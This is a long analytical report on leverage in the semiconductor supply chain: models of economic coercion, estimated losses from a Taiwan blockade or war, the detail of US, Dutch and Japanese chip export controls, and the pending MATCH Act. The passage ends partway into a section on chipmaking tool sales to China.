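Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that a country has power over a trading partner when the partner would suffer more if the trade stopped. His main example was Nazi Germany, which bought so much from its small south-eastern neighbours that they could not do without its trade, while they accounted for only a minor part of Germany's. Akimitsu notes that in the same year Hirschman introduced the sum of squared shares, now called the HHI, originally to measure a country's reliance on a few trading partners.

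Market share alone does not measure the imbalance that Hirschman described. China loses very little revenue when it withholds gallium, because the world uses so little of it, whereas Taiwan would lose its most important industry if it withheld chips.

Hirschman mainly considered pairs of countries, whereas *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) considers networks, in which companies looking for efficiency tend to route their business through a few hubs. A state that controls a hub can cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect) or watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect). To do either, the state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, and laws and agencies that let it act.

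Farrell and Newman's two cases show why jurisdiction alone is not enough. The United States and its European allies could monitor SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments, and exclude countries from it. On the internet, the United States could collect information from American companies but had no domestic institutions for excluding other states. Farrell and Newman mention supply chains only as a likely further case, so their evidence comes from networks that carry messages rather than physical goods.

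The theory still fits parts of the chip industry well. Dutch control over ASML's exports meets both conditions, and China's gallium licences may have had a panopticon effect if Beijing used them to learn who was re-exporting the metal.

When several governments share control of a supply chain, each one's power to block supply depends largely on whether their companies' products are substitutes. An EUV machine needs German mirrors and an American light source, so either Germany or the United States could in principle block its supply on its own. Etching machines come from competing American and Japanese firms, so a ban by one government would mostly send customers to the other country's firms.

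### How a dominant state combines threats

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, put this kind of power into a formal model. A firm orders inputs, receives them, and then either pays or cheats. Courts can recover only part of what it owes, so suppliers rely on the threat of refusing its future orders. The firm will pay as long as

gain from cheating ≤ value of the future trade it would lose

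As an invented example, suppose a firm's future business is worth 100 if it can buy from two suppliers, 80 if it can buy from only one, and nothing if it can buy from neither. Each supplier acting alone can threaten a loss of 20, so it can safely trust the firm with 20, which makes 40 in total. If both agree to stop selling to the firm when it cheats either of them, the firm stands to lose all 100, so together they can trust it with 100.

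The firm benefits from the larger orders this trust allows, so a dominant state that organises the joint threat can demand something in return, such as a higher price or a political concession, up to the point where the firm would rather refuse the whole arrangement. Clayton and colleagues prove that the state never does worse by combining all its available threats. They also show that the most useful inputs for making threats are widely used, add a lot of value and have poor substitutes.

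Combining threats adds the most when the inputs can replace one another. If the firm needs both inputs to operate, it loses the full 100 when one supplier refuses, so the second threat adds nothing. This suggests that Washington needed Japanese cooperation much more for controls on etching machines than for controls on a part that only an American firm makes.

The state may also want to influence others beyond the firm it is pressing. Clayton and colleagues cite American pressure on European governments and companies to stop buying Huawei's network equipment. In their model, the equipment becomes more useful as more customers adopt it, so each European customer that drops Huawei also makes its equipment less attractive in countries where the United States has little influence.

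### Cheap dependence or costly self-supply

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026), by the same three economists, examines how a target can defend itself. A target that refuses the dominant state's demands now loses access to its inputs, which is closer to how export controls work. The most the state can demand is how much better off the target is with those inputs than without them.

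An example, again with invented numbers, shows why a country might pay for an inferior alternative. The country's chip-using industries produce 100 a year with imported chips. Without imports, those industries would produce 40 a year, or 80 if the country had spent 15 a year maintaining a domestic foundry.

| | No domestic foundry | Domestic foundry |
|---|---|---|
| Output with imports | 100 | 100 |
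| Output if cut off | 40 | 80 |
| Most the supplier can demand | 60 | 20 |
| Annual cost of the foundry | 0 | 15 |
| What the country keeps if the supplier demands the maximum | 40 | 65 |

The foundry is worth having even if the country never has to rely on it, because it improves the country's bargaining position. If the supplier might never make demands, the foundry in this case pays for itself only if the chance of a maximum demand in a given year is above 37.5 per cent. A country that trusts its supplier enough to put the chance below that is right not to spend the money.

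The supplier can also do better by demanding less. Suppose it could bind itself never to demand more than 25. The country would then keep 75 without a foundry, which is more than the 65 it would keep with one, and the supplier would get 25 instead of 20. Clayton and colleagues conclude more generally that a dominant state can gain from rules that limit its own coercion, because such rules discourage others from building alternatives. It is hard to make such a promise believable, especially after the supplier has already used its power. Determining whether American controls have sped up Chinese substitution requires production data rather than theory.

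The main example is payment systems, which become more useful as more banks join. A country that builds its own system makes the shared one smaller and less useful to everyone else. Each country ignores that loss to others, so they build more duplicate systems than they would if they decided together. Foundries also have large economies of scale, so a similar argument probably applies to them.

Leverage rises very steeply as a supplier approaches a monopoly. Clayton and colleagues use a standard production function in which the buyer's cost for a group of inputs, after losing a supplier, is multiplied by

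(1 − s)^(−1/(e − 1))

where s is the lost supplier's share of spending and e, which must be above 1 here, measures how easily buyers can switch. If e is 5, losing a supplier with half the market raises the cost by 19 per cent. For a supplier with 85 per cent the increase is 61 per cent, and for one with 95 per cent it is 111 per cent. A concentration index understates this difference, because squaring 95 gives only a quarter more than squaring 85. A modest second source can therefore remove much of a near-monopolist's power without replacing most of its output.

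The result also depends heavily on e, the assumed ease of switching. If e is 3 instead of 5, losing the 85 per cent supplier raises the cost by 158 per cent. No one has a reliable value of e for most steps in the chip chain, and the right value depends on how long buyers have to adapt.

### Simulated losses from a blockade or war

In the best-documented recent simulation, Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that a war between China and the United States over Taiwan would reduce world GDP by 9.6 per cent, or $10.6 trillion, in the first year. A blockade without a war would reduce it by 5.3 per cent. TechNews' *彭博：若爆台海戰爭將衝擊全球，歐盟首年經損 2 兆美元* (2026) reports a newer Bloomberg estimate, from June, that a war would reduce world GDP by just over 8 per cent. The European Union would lose about $2 trillion in the first year, with Germany suffering most among the members.

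The February simulation starts from Taiwan's share of production capacity in 2024, which was 62 per cent for the most advanced logic chips and 31 per cent for less advanced ones. Bloomberg Economics then applies a "golden screw" rule, under which a factory that loses a given share of its chips loses about the same share of its output. In a blockade, production falls by 60 per cent for advanced electronics and 30 per cent for cars and household electronics. In a war, China also stops exporting its own chips, and production outside China falls by 75 per cent for advanced electronics and 65 per cent for other chip-using industries.

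In the simulated war, trade between the United States and China also stops completely, American allies and China impose tariffs on each other, and fighting disrupts ports across East Asia. The model adds a shock to financial markets similar in scale to the one after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

Other researchers get very different results for a blockade. The Institute for Economics and Peace, which publishes Vision of Humanity, puts the world's loss at only 2.8 per cent. The table gives first-year falls in GDP:

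| Economy | War (Bloomberg Economics) | Blockade (Bloomberg Economics) | Blockade (Vision of Humanity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 9.6% | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| Taiwan | 40% | 12.5% | nearly 40% |
| China | 11% | 8.9% | 7% |
| United States | 6.6% | 3.2% | not given |

Bloomberg's estimate of the loss from a blockade is almost twice the Institute's for the world but only about a third of the Institute's for Taiwan. For a war, Bloomberg Economics assumes Taiwan's 40 per cent loss from other modern conflicts rather than deriving it from the simulation.

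A confidential study that McKinsey wrote for the American chip industry in 2022 estimated that losing Taiwan's chips would cut economic output by 11 per cent in the United States and 16 per cent in China, according to Mickle's *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*. Both figures exceed Bloomberg's estimated losses for an entire war. The Western Journal's *A China-Taiwan War Could Bring The Global Economy to Its Knees* cites an older Rhodium Group estimate that chip-dependent industries would lose up to $1.6 trillion a year in revenue under a blockade. This figure isn't comparable with a fall in GDP, because revenue counts the same component again each time a company resells it inside a larger product.

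Bloomberg has also lowered its own estimate of what a war would cost China, from 16.7 per cent of GDP in an earlier version cited in USIP's *Costly Conflict* to 11 per cent in February 2026. China's dependence on Taiwan is unlikely to have fallen by a third in that time, so most of the change presumably comes from the modelling.

### How much of the loss comes from chips

Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war would shrink South Korea's economy by 23 per cent. Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%* attributes 15.5 points of that fall, about two-thirds, to semiconductors, 6 to trade and 1.5 to finance. This split may not hold elsewhere, because South Korea is unusually exposed to both electronics and shipping.

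Industries that use chips as direct inputs produce 5.3 per cent of the world's value added (the match with the blockade loss is a coincidence). If a blockade cut their output by 30 to 60 per cent, the direct loss would be roughly 1.6 to 3.2 per cent of world output. The rest of Bloomberg's estimate must come from knock-on effects, such as carmakers buying less steel, and from trade and financial disruption. Including those knock-on effects, Bloomberg Economics attributes most of the blockade's damage to the chip shortage.

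AI has little weight in these estimates because the tables of trade between industries date from 2022, before the boom in accelerators. Bloomberg Economics warns that a collapse in AI investment could make the American loss larger than its model implies. Existing data centres would keep running on their current chips, so the immediate loss to AI developers would be new capacity, which GDP estimates measure poorly.

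### What Arizona changes

New plants outside Taiwan help some industries more than others. Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that losing Taiwan's chips would put up to 1.9 million BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen vehicles at risk in 2026. The shortage would still be serious in 2030, with about 1 million vehicles at risk, even as production expands in the United States and Europe.

Under the golden screw rule, new capacity elsewhere reduces the loss roughly in proportion to the fall in Taiwan's share. If Taiwan's share of advanced chips fell from 62 to 50 per cent, a blockade would cut advanced electronics production by about 50 per cent instead of about 60. Accelerators would benefit less, because as long as TSMC packages its Arizona dies in Taiwan, a new fab mostly shifts the stoppage from fabrication to packaging.

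Mickle cites a forecast by the industry association SEMI that American chipmaking capacity will grow by half through 2030 but still be only about 10 per cent of the world total, much as it was in 2020, because other countries are expanding too. TSMC has since agreed to buy land for at least five more plants in Phoenix. Industry executives say chips made in the United States cost over 25 per cent more. An unofficial Taiwanese rule also requires TSMC to introduce its newest technology in Taiwan first.

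The foundry example helps explain why buyers are reluctant to pay this premium. A chip designer that pays extra for American production loses ground to its rivals every year, while a crisis would hurt those rivals too. Bill Wiseman of McKinsey says executives reason that if they are ruined, so is everyone else. The country bears the wider cost of a cutoff, so it has a stronger reason than any single company to pay for a second source.

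### Where the models are weakest

The golden screw rule allows almost no substitution. Electronics companies would have fewer options without Taiwan than chipmakers had during the helium shortage, but they would still give scarce chips to their most valuable products first. Bloomberg Economics expects inventories to run out within weeks, whereas the McKinsey study found that many large American technology companies had enough chips for several months. Three months of inventory would cover a quarter of the year that Bloomberg Economics simulates.

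Bloomberg Economics also assumes that the crisis lasts a full year, for simplicity and comparability, though it considers a few months of war plausible. A shorter war would not necessarily cause a proportionally smaller loss, because damaged fabs could stay closed long after the fighting ended. The rule could also understate the loss if the missing chips had no replacement. If every chip-dependent industry stopped, the world's loss in a war would exceed 15 per cent.

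The larger gap in the theory is retaliation. Both Clayton models centre on one dominant state that makes an offer the target can only accept or refuse, although an extension to the first covers competition between several dominant states. Everyone in the models also knows the consequences of refusal, so targets comply and the state need not carry out its threats. Such models can explain why a threat works, but they are poorly suited to a dispute in which chip controls lead to mineral bans and each side misjudges the other.

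Bloomberg Economics models retaliation mostly as proportionate tariffs, which stand in for all kinds of sanctions. Its February estimate for the United States leaves out a Chinese ban on critical minerals and magnets, which Bloomberg considers likely in a war. The simulations are better at comparing scenarios than at predicting losses, and none can show whether the expected damage would deter an attack. In 2021, American chip executives doubted that Xi would accept such harm to China's economy. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told them that governments sometimes accept such harm.

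### Concentration as an aid to AI governance

Some researchers who want governments to be able to restrain AI see the narrow supply chain as an asset. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that so few plants make advanced AI chips that governments could track all new production. Tracking would become much harder if manufacturing spread, and Barnett rates that spread as difficult to reverse.

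*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would depend on such tracking. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit that some existing models already exceed. It would also ban any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored sites. Inspectors could count chips as they left the factory and follow them to approved data centres, making it harder for a secret project to obtain new ones.

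Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for hidden data centres, partly because developers may learn to spread one training run across many small sites. They add that export controls can help by concentrating computing power in fewer countries, so fewer governments must cooperate. All three proposals come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers advanced AI a possible cause of human extinction, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

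The case for more suppliers starts from the danger of losing an input altogether, which Akimitsu thinks governments can reduce by building capacity elsewhere. The world's dependence on Taiwan for its best processors makes the supply easy to monitor, but it also means that a disruption there could do serious damage worldwide.

Resilience and monitoring conflict less than they appear to. Resilience requires plants far enough apart that one disaster can't stop them all, while monitoring requires a manageable number of known plants whose governments admit inspectors. Another TSMC fab in Arizona would improve resilience and add only one large, conspicuous building to the inspectors' list. A separate Chinese supply chain would be a bigger problem for an agreement that excluded China, but the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would give inspectors access to Chinese fabs too.

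Coercion is harder to reconcile with monitoring. A second supplier with 15 per cent of a market can greatly weaken a dominant state's leverage while adding only a few sites for inspectors to visit. But if other countries don't trust that state, and it uses its leverage so often that they build their own supply chains, it may also lose the ability to track new chips. Scher and colleagues warn that the bottlenecks are more likely to loosen the longer governments wait for an agreement.

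## The text of the export controls: which steps they cover

US export controls have covered advanced chipmaking tools as well as AI chips since 7 October 2022, when a single rule first restricted China's access to both. Later rules added memory, design software and contract manufacturing. Coverage is much more limited for the parts inside the tools, the servicing of machines already in China, and fabs that officially make only mature chips. The MATCH Act, a bill that Congress may pass this month, would close some of these gaps.

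### The legal instruments

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes most American export controls on chips. It can require a licence because of what the item is, who is buying it, what the buyer will do with it, or who is helping.

The Commerce Control List defines goods by technical specification and gives each entry a code, such as 3A090 for AI chips and 3B001 for advanced chipmaking tools. Whether a listed item needs a licence depends on its destination. The strictest chip rules apply to Macau and to Country Group D:5, a list of 22 countries under American arms embargoes that includes China, Russia and Iran. BIS reviews some licence applications with a presumption of denial, others with a presumption of approval, and the rest case by case. An administration can therefore loosen the controls a great deal without taking anything off the list.

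The Entity List names organisations rather than goods, so a part too basic to be on the Control List can still need a licence if the buyer is Huawei.

End-use rules depend on the buyer's purpose. A seller needs a licence for anything under US jurisdiction, including solvent, if it knows the item will help make chips at a Chinese fab that produces "advanced-node" chips. These are roughly logic chips at 16/14 nm or below and the denser kinds of memory. "Knowledge" includes having reason to know, so a seller can't avoid the requirement by not asking questions. BIS also publishes warning signs that sellers must investigate, such as an order for a leading-edge tool from a fab that supposedly makes only mature chips.

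The export controls require US persons (American citizens, residents and firms) to have a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even if the equipment they work on is entirely foreign.

The foreign direct product rule extends American jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American technology, software or machines. As written, it is very broad. A Korean etching machine, for example, contains control chips, and the fab that made them almost certainly used some American tools. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) tells sellers to treat a single chip inside a foreign tool as a sign that the rule applies. However, the rule generally exempts tools shipped from a list of allied countries that have their own controls. The list includes the Netherlands and Japan but not South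 Korea or Taiwan.

### What successive rules added

The October 2022 rule created the entries for AI chips and for the tools that make advanced chips, the end-use rule for fabs, and new limits on US persons. It also applied to foreign foundries, since a chip that TSMC makes with American tools is a foreign direct product. But an AI chip needed a licence only if it exceeded thresholds for both computing power and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept the computing power of its H100 but had slower links.

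The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the link-speed test in October 2023. It also extended the controls to more types of tool, required licences for AI chips bound for many other countries through which buyers might reroute them, and added 13 Chinese organisations involved in AI chip design to the Entity List. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) says the rule aims to limit China's ability to modernise its military, but the rule also applies to civilian buyers. BIS cites China's policy of military-civil fusion, which seeks to remove the barriers between commercial research and the defence industry. If that policy works as intended, a Chinese buyer's promise of civilian use gives little assurance that the military won't benefit.

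The December 2024 rule reached furthest upstream. It created the foreign direct product rules for chipmaking tools described above, and for the first time it controlled HBM sold separately from a processor. An HBM stack needs a licence if its bandwidth divided by its area exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. An HBM3 stack delivers 819 gigabytes per second from roughly 110 mm², or about 7 per square millimetre. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold. The HBM rule does not apply to memory already packaged with a processor, because the chip rules govern the whole package.

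The same rule clarified that a supplier of design software needs a licence if it knows that a customer will use the software to design an advanced-node chip for production in China. If a Chinese company designs a chip for a foreign foundry to make, the chip rules apply instead. BIS also specified that a licence key, the code that unlocks a program, needs the same permission as the program.

Memory makers had meanwhile found a gap in the definition of advanced DRAM, which depended on a half-pitch of 18 nm or less. A fab could fit more memory into the same area by using compact cells or stacking them, without shrinking the half-pitch. BIS replaced the half-pitch test with limits on memory cell area and memory per square millimetre.

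In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule aimed at customers who mislead foundries. Under the 2023 rule, foundries were supposed to be suspicious of designs with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but some restricted chips had fewer. A customer could also order dies just below that number and have another company join them into a more powerful package. The new rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), requires a foundry to presume that any logic chip at 16/14 nm or below is a restricted AI chip. The foundry can overcome the presumption if BIS trusts the designer, or if the foundry or an approved packaging company confirms that the finished chip has few enough transistors. The rule is meant to stop leaks like the TSMC dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C.

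In the same week, the Biden administration issued the much broader AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for trusted buyers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* gives 15 May as exporters' deadline for complying with most of the rule. The Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally rescind it until November 2026.

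### Total processing performance

American rules measure a chip's computing power by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, and the peak must not include speed gained by skipping zeros. Multiplying by the number of bits makes arithmetic at different bit lengths comparable. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. At 16 bits it does half as many operations, so its TPP is the same.

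Since October 2023, a data-centre chip has fallen into the most restricted category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP divided by die area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. The second test is meant to stop companies from splitting a powerful chip into several small ones. A less restricted category begins at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

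Nvidia designed the H20 for China to stay under these thresholds. Its TPP is about 2,370 and its density about 2.9, just short of both tests for the lower category. But TPP does not measure memory bandwidth, which is higher on the H20 than on the H100 and makes the H20 a good chip for generating text.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | US policy on sales to China, early December 2026 |
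|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | about 2,370 | 4,000 | Licence required since April 2025 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 3,350 | Case by case, under the H200 rule |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

### Licences for the H20 and H200

The H20 needed no export licence until April 2025, when the US government told Nvidia that the chip now required one. In July the government said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15 per cent of the revenue from the licensed sales. The Control List thresholds did not change during this period.

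President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 per cent. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, only just qualifies.

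The conditions require an exporter to certify that the order will not delay chips for American customers or take foundry capacity from them. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each batch, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. Military users remain excluded, although BIS has to rely largely on the buyer's paperwork and its own checks to identify them.

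According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s and tells investors to expect no revenue from China, though it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October.

### Remote access

Until last month, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could usually rent them, for example by sending its work over the internet to a data centre in Malaysia. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

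The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that they know will provide more than 12 million in total processing performance (TPP) to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another D:5 country. That threshold equals about 760 H100s at 15,800 TPP each, close to the 750 that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites from TechCrunch, or about 330 Blackwell chips.

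At 40 per cent of peak speed, 750 H100s would do about 2 × 10²⁴ operations in three months. That is twice the limit on training runs in the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, but far below what leading developers use. A company can't get around the threshold by spreading one cluster over several sites, because the rule counts "linked data centers" that share work together. Renting from several unconnected providers still seems possible, though this would suit a company serving many users better than one training a single large model.

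The rule also applies to chips that have already left the United States. If a data centre begins to supply more than the permitted amount to Chinese companies, its owner or operator needs a licence (National Law Review, 2026). Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. Online shops and social media companies can still rent chips for systems that only recommend products or content.

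Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences whatever their use, unless the buyer is an American company and the exporter files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved buyers. The rule also tightens the foundry presumption. For example, chip designers from the five countries can no longer rely on a low transistor count to rebut it, and generally must be designers that BIS trusts.

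The rule's legal basis is less secure than its wording suggests. BIS maintains that exports of chips "for an entity" in China have needed a licence since 2023, and that this always included cases where a Chinese company was the main remote user. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the 2023 text did not expressly mention rented computing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's statements about past deployments contestable. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a House-passed bill that would give it clear authority over rentals. A court could read that support as a sign that existing law was not enough.

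### Coverage by step

The Netherlands and Japan have their own export control lists, which mainly cover chipmaking tools. The Dutch government blocks exports of EUV machines and has required licences for ASML's newer immersion machines since 2023 and for the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i since September 2024. Japan added 23 types of tool to its list in July 2023, including tools for deposition, etching and cleaning. In the table below, a dash means that neither country has a leading supplier at that step, so American rules matter far more.

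| Step | US rules | Dutch and Japanese rules | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | Any item under US jurisdiction bound for an advanced fab | A few listed materials | Foreign gases and chemicals |
| Subcomponents | Listed parts for Chinese toolmakers | Some listed parts | Ordinary parts and many allied ones |
| Tools | Advanced tools, and more types for some Entity List fabs | EUV, immersion DUV and other advanced tools | Tools for fabs that report making mature chips |
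| Servicing | Licence needed for US firms and citizens at advanced fabs | Servicing allowed | Dutch and Japanese firms can continue |
| Design software | Software for advanced chips to be made in China | – | Software that China already has or develops |
| Foundry work | AI chips, with a presumption at 16/14 nm and below | – | Chinese foundries |
| HBM | All current stacks, if sold separately | – | HBM inside accelerators that China may buy |
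| Packaging | Checks on who designed the chip and how large it is | – | Chinese packaging firms and many bonding tools |
| Finished chips | Licences based on TPP and density | – | Licensed sales |
| Remote access | More than 12 million TPP for Chinese companies | – | Smaller clusters without links |

American export controls apply in some form at every step of the supply chain, including the upstream ones. The gaps are mostly where the important supplier is foreign, or where the same item is legal for one Chinese buyer and illegal for another.

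The controls on subcomponents leave out some ordinary parts and some foreign-made ones. An American company selling vacuum valves to a Chinese maker of etching machines needs a licence if the valves appear anywhere on the Control List. If they are too ordinary to be listed, it needs no licence unless the toolmaker is on the Entity List. A Japanese valve made without American technology is outside US jurisdiction. The 2024 rule for certain Entity List companies extends to foreign-made parts, but mainly those "specially designed" for controlled tools, so a general-purpose pump may well not be covered. China can therefore respond to a ban on finished tools by importing parts and building its own.

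The export controls leave a gap in servicing. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are barred from servicing tools in China's advanced fabs, while ASML and Tokyo Electron still can. Both keep full-time staff at customers' fabs to calibrate machines and replace worn parts. Servicing in China can provide up to a quarter of a toolmaker's income.

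Immersion DUV machines all have about the same resolution limit. American rules separate newer machines from older ones by overlay, which is how accurately a machine aligns one layer with another: within 1.5 nm for the newer group and 2.4 nm for the older one. This distinction matters less than it seems because, although better overlay helps a great deal with multiple patterning, a fab can use an older machine for the same job if it accepts lower yields. The Dutch government can still license an older machine for a fab that makes mature chips.

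That fab's later activity is hard to police because many of the rules apply to single factories. Each building counts as a separate "facility" under the end-use rule, so a company can make advanced chips in one building and buy tools relatively freely for another. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells sellers to treat two buildings as one if a physical connection lets wafers pass between them. BIS also created an exception that lets a listed fab buy older equipment if it makes no advanced chips. Sellers must notify BIS 45 days ahead, report the installation, and confirm once a year that the tools are still making mature chips. These precautions are sensible, but only one company was eligible for the exception when it began.

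### The MATCH Act

Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the original bill banned exports of certain tools to any buyer in China. It also required BIS to presume against licences for all fabs and affiliates of SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. That presumption covered spare parts and technical support as well as new tools.

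The nationwide ban would remove the distinction between advanced and mature fabs for immersion lithography, and naming whole companies would remove it for other tools at the five firms. The bill would also cover new subsidiaries automatically, whereas under the Entity List as it stood in the spring, officials had to assess each subsidiary separately.

Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If they did not, the United States would apply the foreign direct product rule to their companies' tools and remove the exemption that ASML and Tokyo Electron now rely on. ChinaTalk notes that a company defying the rule could face fines or lose access to American technology. Losing that access would be hard for ASML, which depends on Cymer's American-made light sources.

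Two amendments have narrowed the bill. The first removed cryogenic etching tools, which etch wafers at very low temperatures, from the nationwide ban, leaving immersion lithography as the only technology it covers. Under the second, Eastland reports, foreign companies would need American permission to service restricted tools, whereas an earlier version would have barred them from doing so. This change gives back to the Commerce Department some of the discretion the sponsors wanted to take away.

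Lawmakers have advanced the bill by attaching it to the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add it along with two other bills. The House's version of the act had no comparable provisions, and negotiators had still not settled the matter on 23 November, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to all three bills, the last of the lawmakers whose approval was needed to do so. Both chambers still have to pass the final text, and the president has to sign it.

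The companion bills deal with finished chips. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access, but would apparently leave the H200 under case-by-case review. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way of tracking their location or inventory. Last year Nvidia helped get a different chip bill, the Gain AI Act, removed from the defence act at a similar stage, so there is precedent for a late change.

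### The arguments over the bill

The sponsors argue that Chinese companies buy equipment for older plants and then move it to more advanced work. Company-wide controls would make this harder, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). The sponsors also want American and foreign toolmakers to face the same limits, since American firms have given up business that their competitors kept. Matching limits would stop Chinese buyers from switching to Japanese machines.

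The bill's limits on servicing could affect Chinese fabs soonest. Some experts cited by ChinaTalk think that China's advanced tools would stop working within a year without foreign support, but that seems too confident, because the service engineers whom ASML and Tokyo Electron employ in China are mostly Chinese and could work for the fabs or local contractors instead. The sponsors' best reply is that engineers can't do much without parts. DUV machines, for example, need replacement lasers, which usually come from Cymer or the Japanese firm Gigaphoton. A Chinese company, RSLaser, may be able to supply some, and the bill is vague about whether suppliers such as Gigaphoton would have to stop supplying them. Chinese fabs would therefore probably lose output gradually, and how much they lost would depend on their stocks of parts and on how strictly the US government enforced the law.

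The Dutch government's basic objection is that it should decide its own export controls. Since 2023 its ministers have insisted that the Netherlands makes its own security assessments and will not simply copy American measures, but a deadline backed by the foreign direct product rule leaves it little choice. Supporters of the bill reply that Washington has already waited years for its allies to match its rules, and that the bill begins with negotiation. The Senate version also puts more weight on positive incentives. None of this fully answers the Dutch objection, because the negotiation has only one acceptable outcome. The bill would also hurt the United States if allied companies responded by designing American technology out of their products, though in lithography that would take many years.

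The bill would cost toolmakers a lot of revenue, because the five groups it names include China's most important chipmakers. ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue this year, and sales like these help pay for research. Toolmakers would keep some of their Chinese revenue, since the nationwide ban covers only immersion machines and Chinese companies outside the five groups could still buy simpler ones.

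Critics also expect the bill to speed up China's efforts to make its own tools. This objection is serious for etching and deposition, because a ban would guarantee customers for Chinese toolmakers that are already competitive. It is weaker for lithography, where Chinese firms are much further behind. The sponsors can also point out that China has pursued self-sufficiency in chips for decades, even without new American laws. Congress dropped cryogenic etching from the bill and kept immersion lithography, which leaves a nationwide ban on the tool that China would find hardest to replace.

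Beijing says the measures threaten global supply chains, and it can retaliate through its export licences for gallium and rare earths. The bill's sponsors have no equally good reply to this risk. The bill's 150-day deadline would fall months after China's current suspensions of its mineral controls expire in January, so Beijing could make renewing the suspensions depend on how Washington enforces the new law.

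## Trade records and investigations: what reached China despite the controls

Most of the chipmaking equipment that reached China after October 2022 arrived legally, because the controls did not cover it, covered it only for other buyers, or allowed it under licence. Smuggling matters mainly for finished chips. The evidence comes from customs data, company accounts, a congressional inquiry and criminal cases, which measure different things and often conflict.

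### Who sold the tools

*Selling the Forges of the Future*, published in October 2025 by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, gives the fullest account of chipmaking tool sales to China. The committee got sales data from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. These five companies supply 80 to 85 per cent of the world's chipmaking tools. Their revenue from China was $38 billion in their 2024 financial years, 66 per cent more than in 2022, and China's share of their total revenue rose from about a quarter to 39 per cent. China provided 44 per cent of Tokyo Electron's revenue in 2024 and 36 per cent at both ASML and Applied Materials, according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025).

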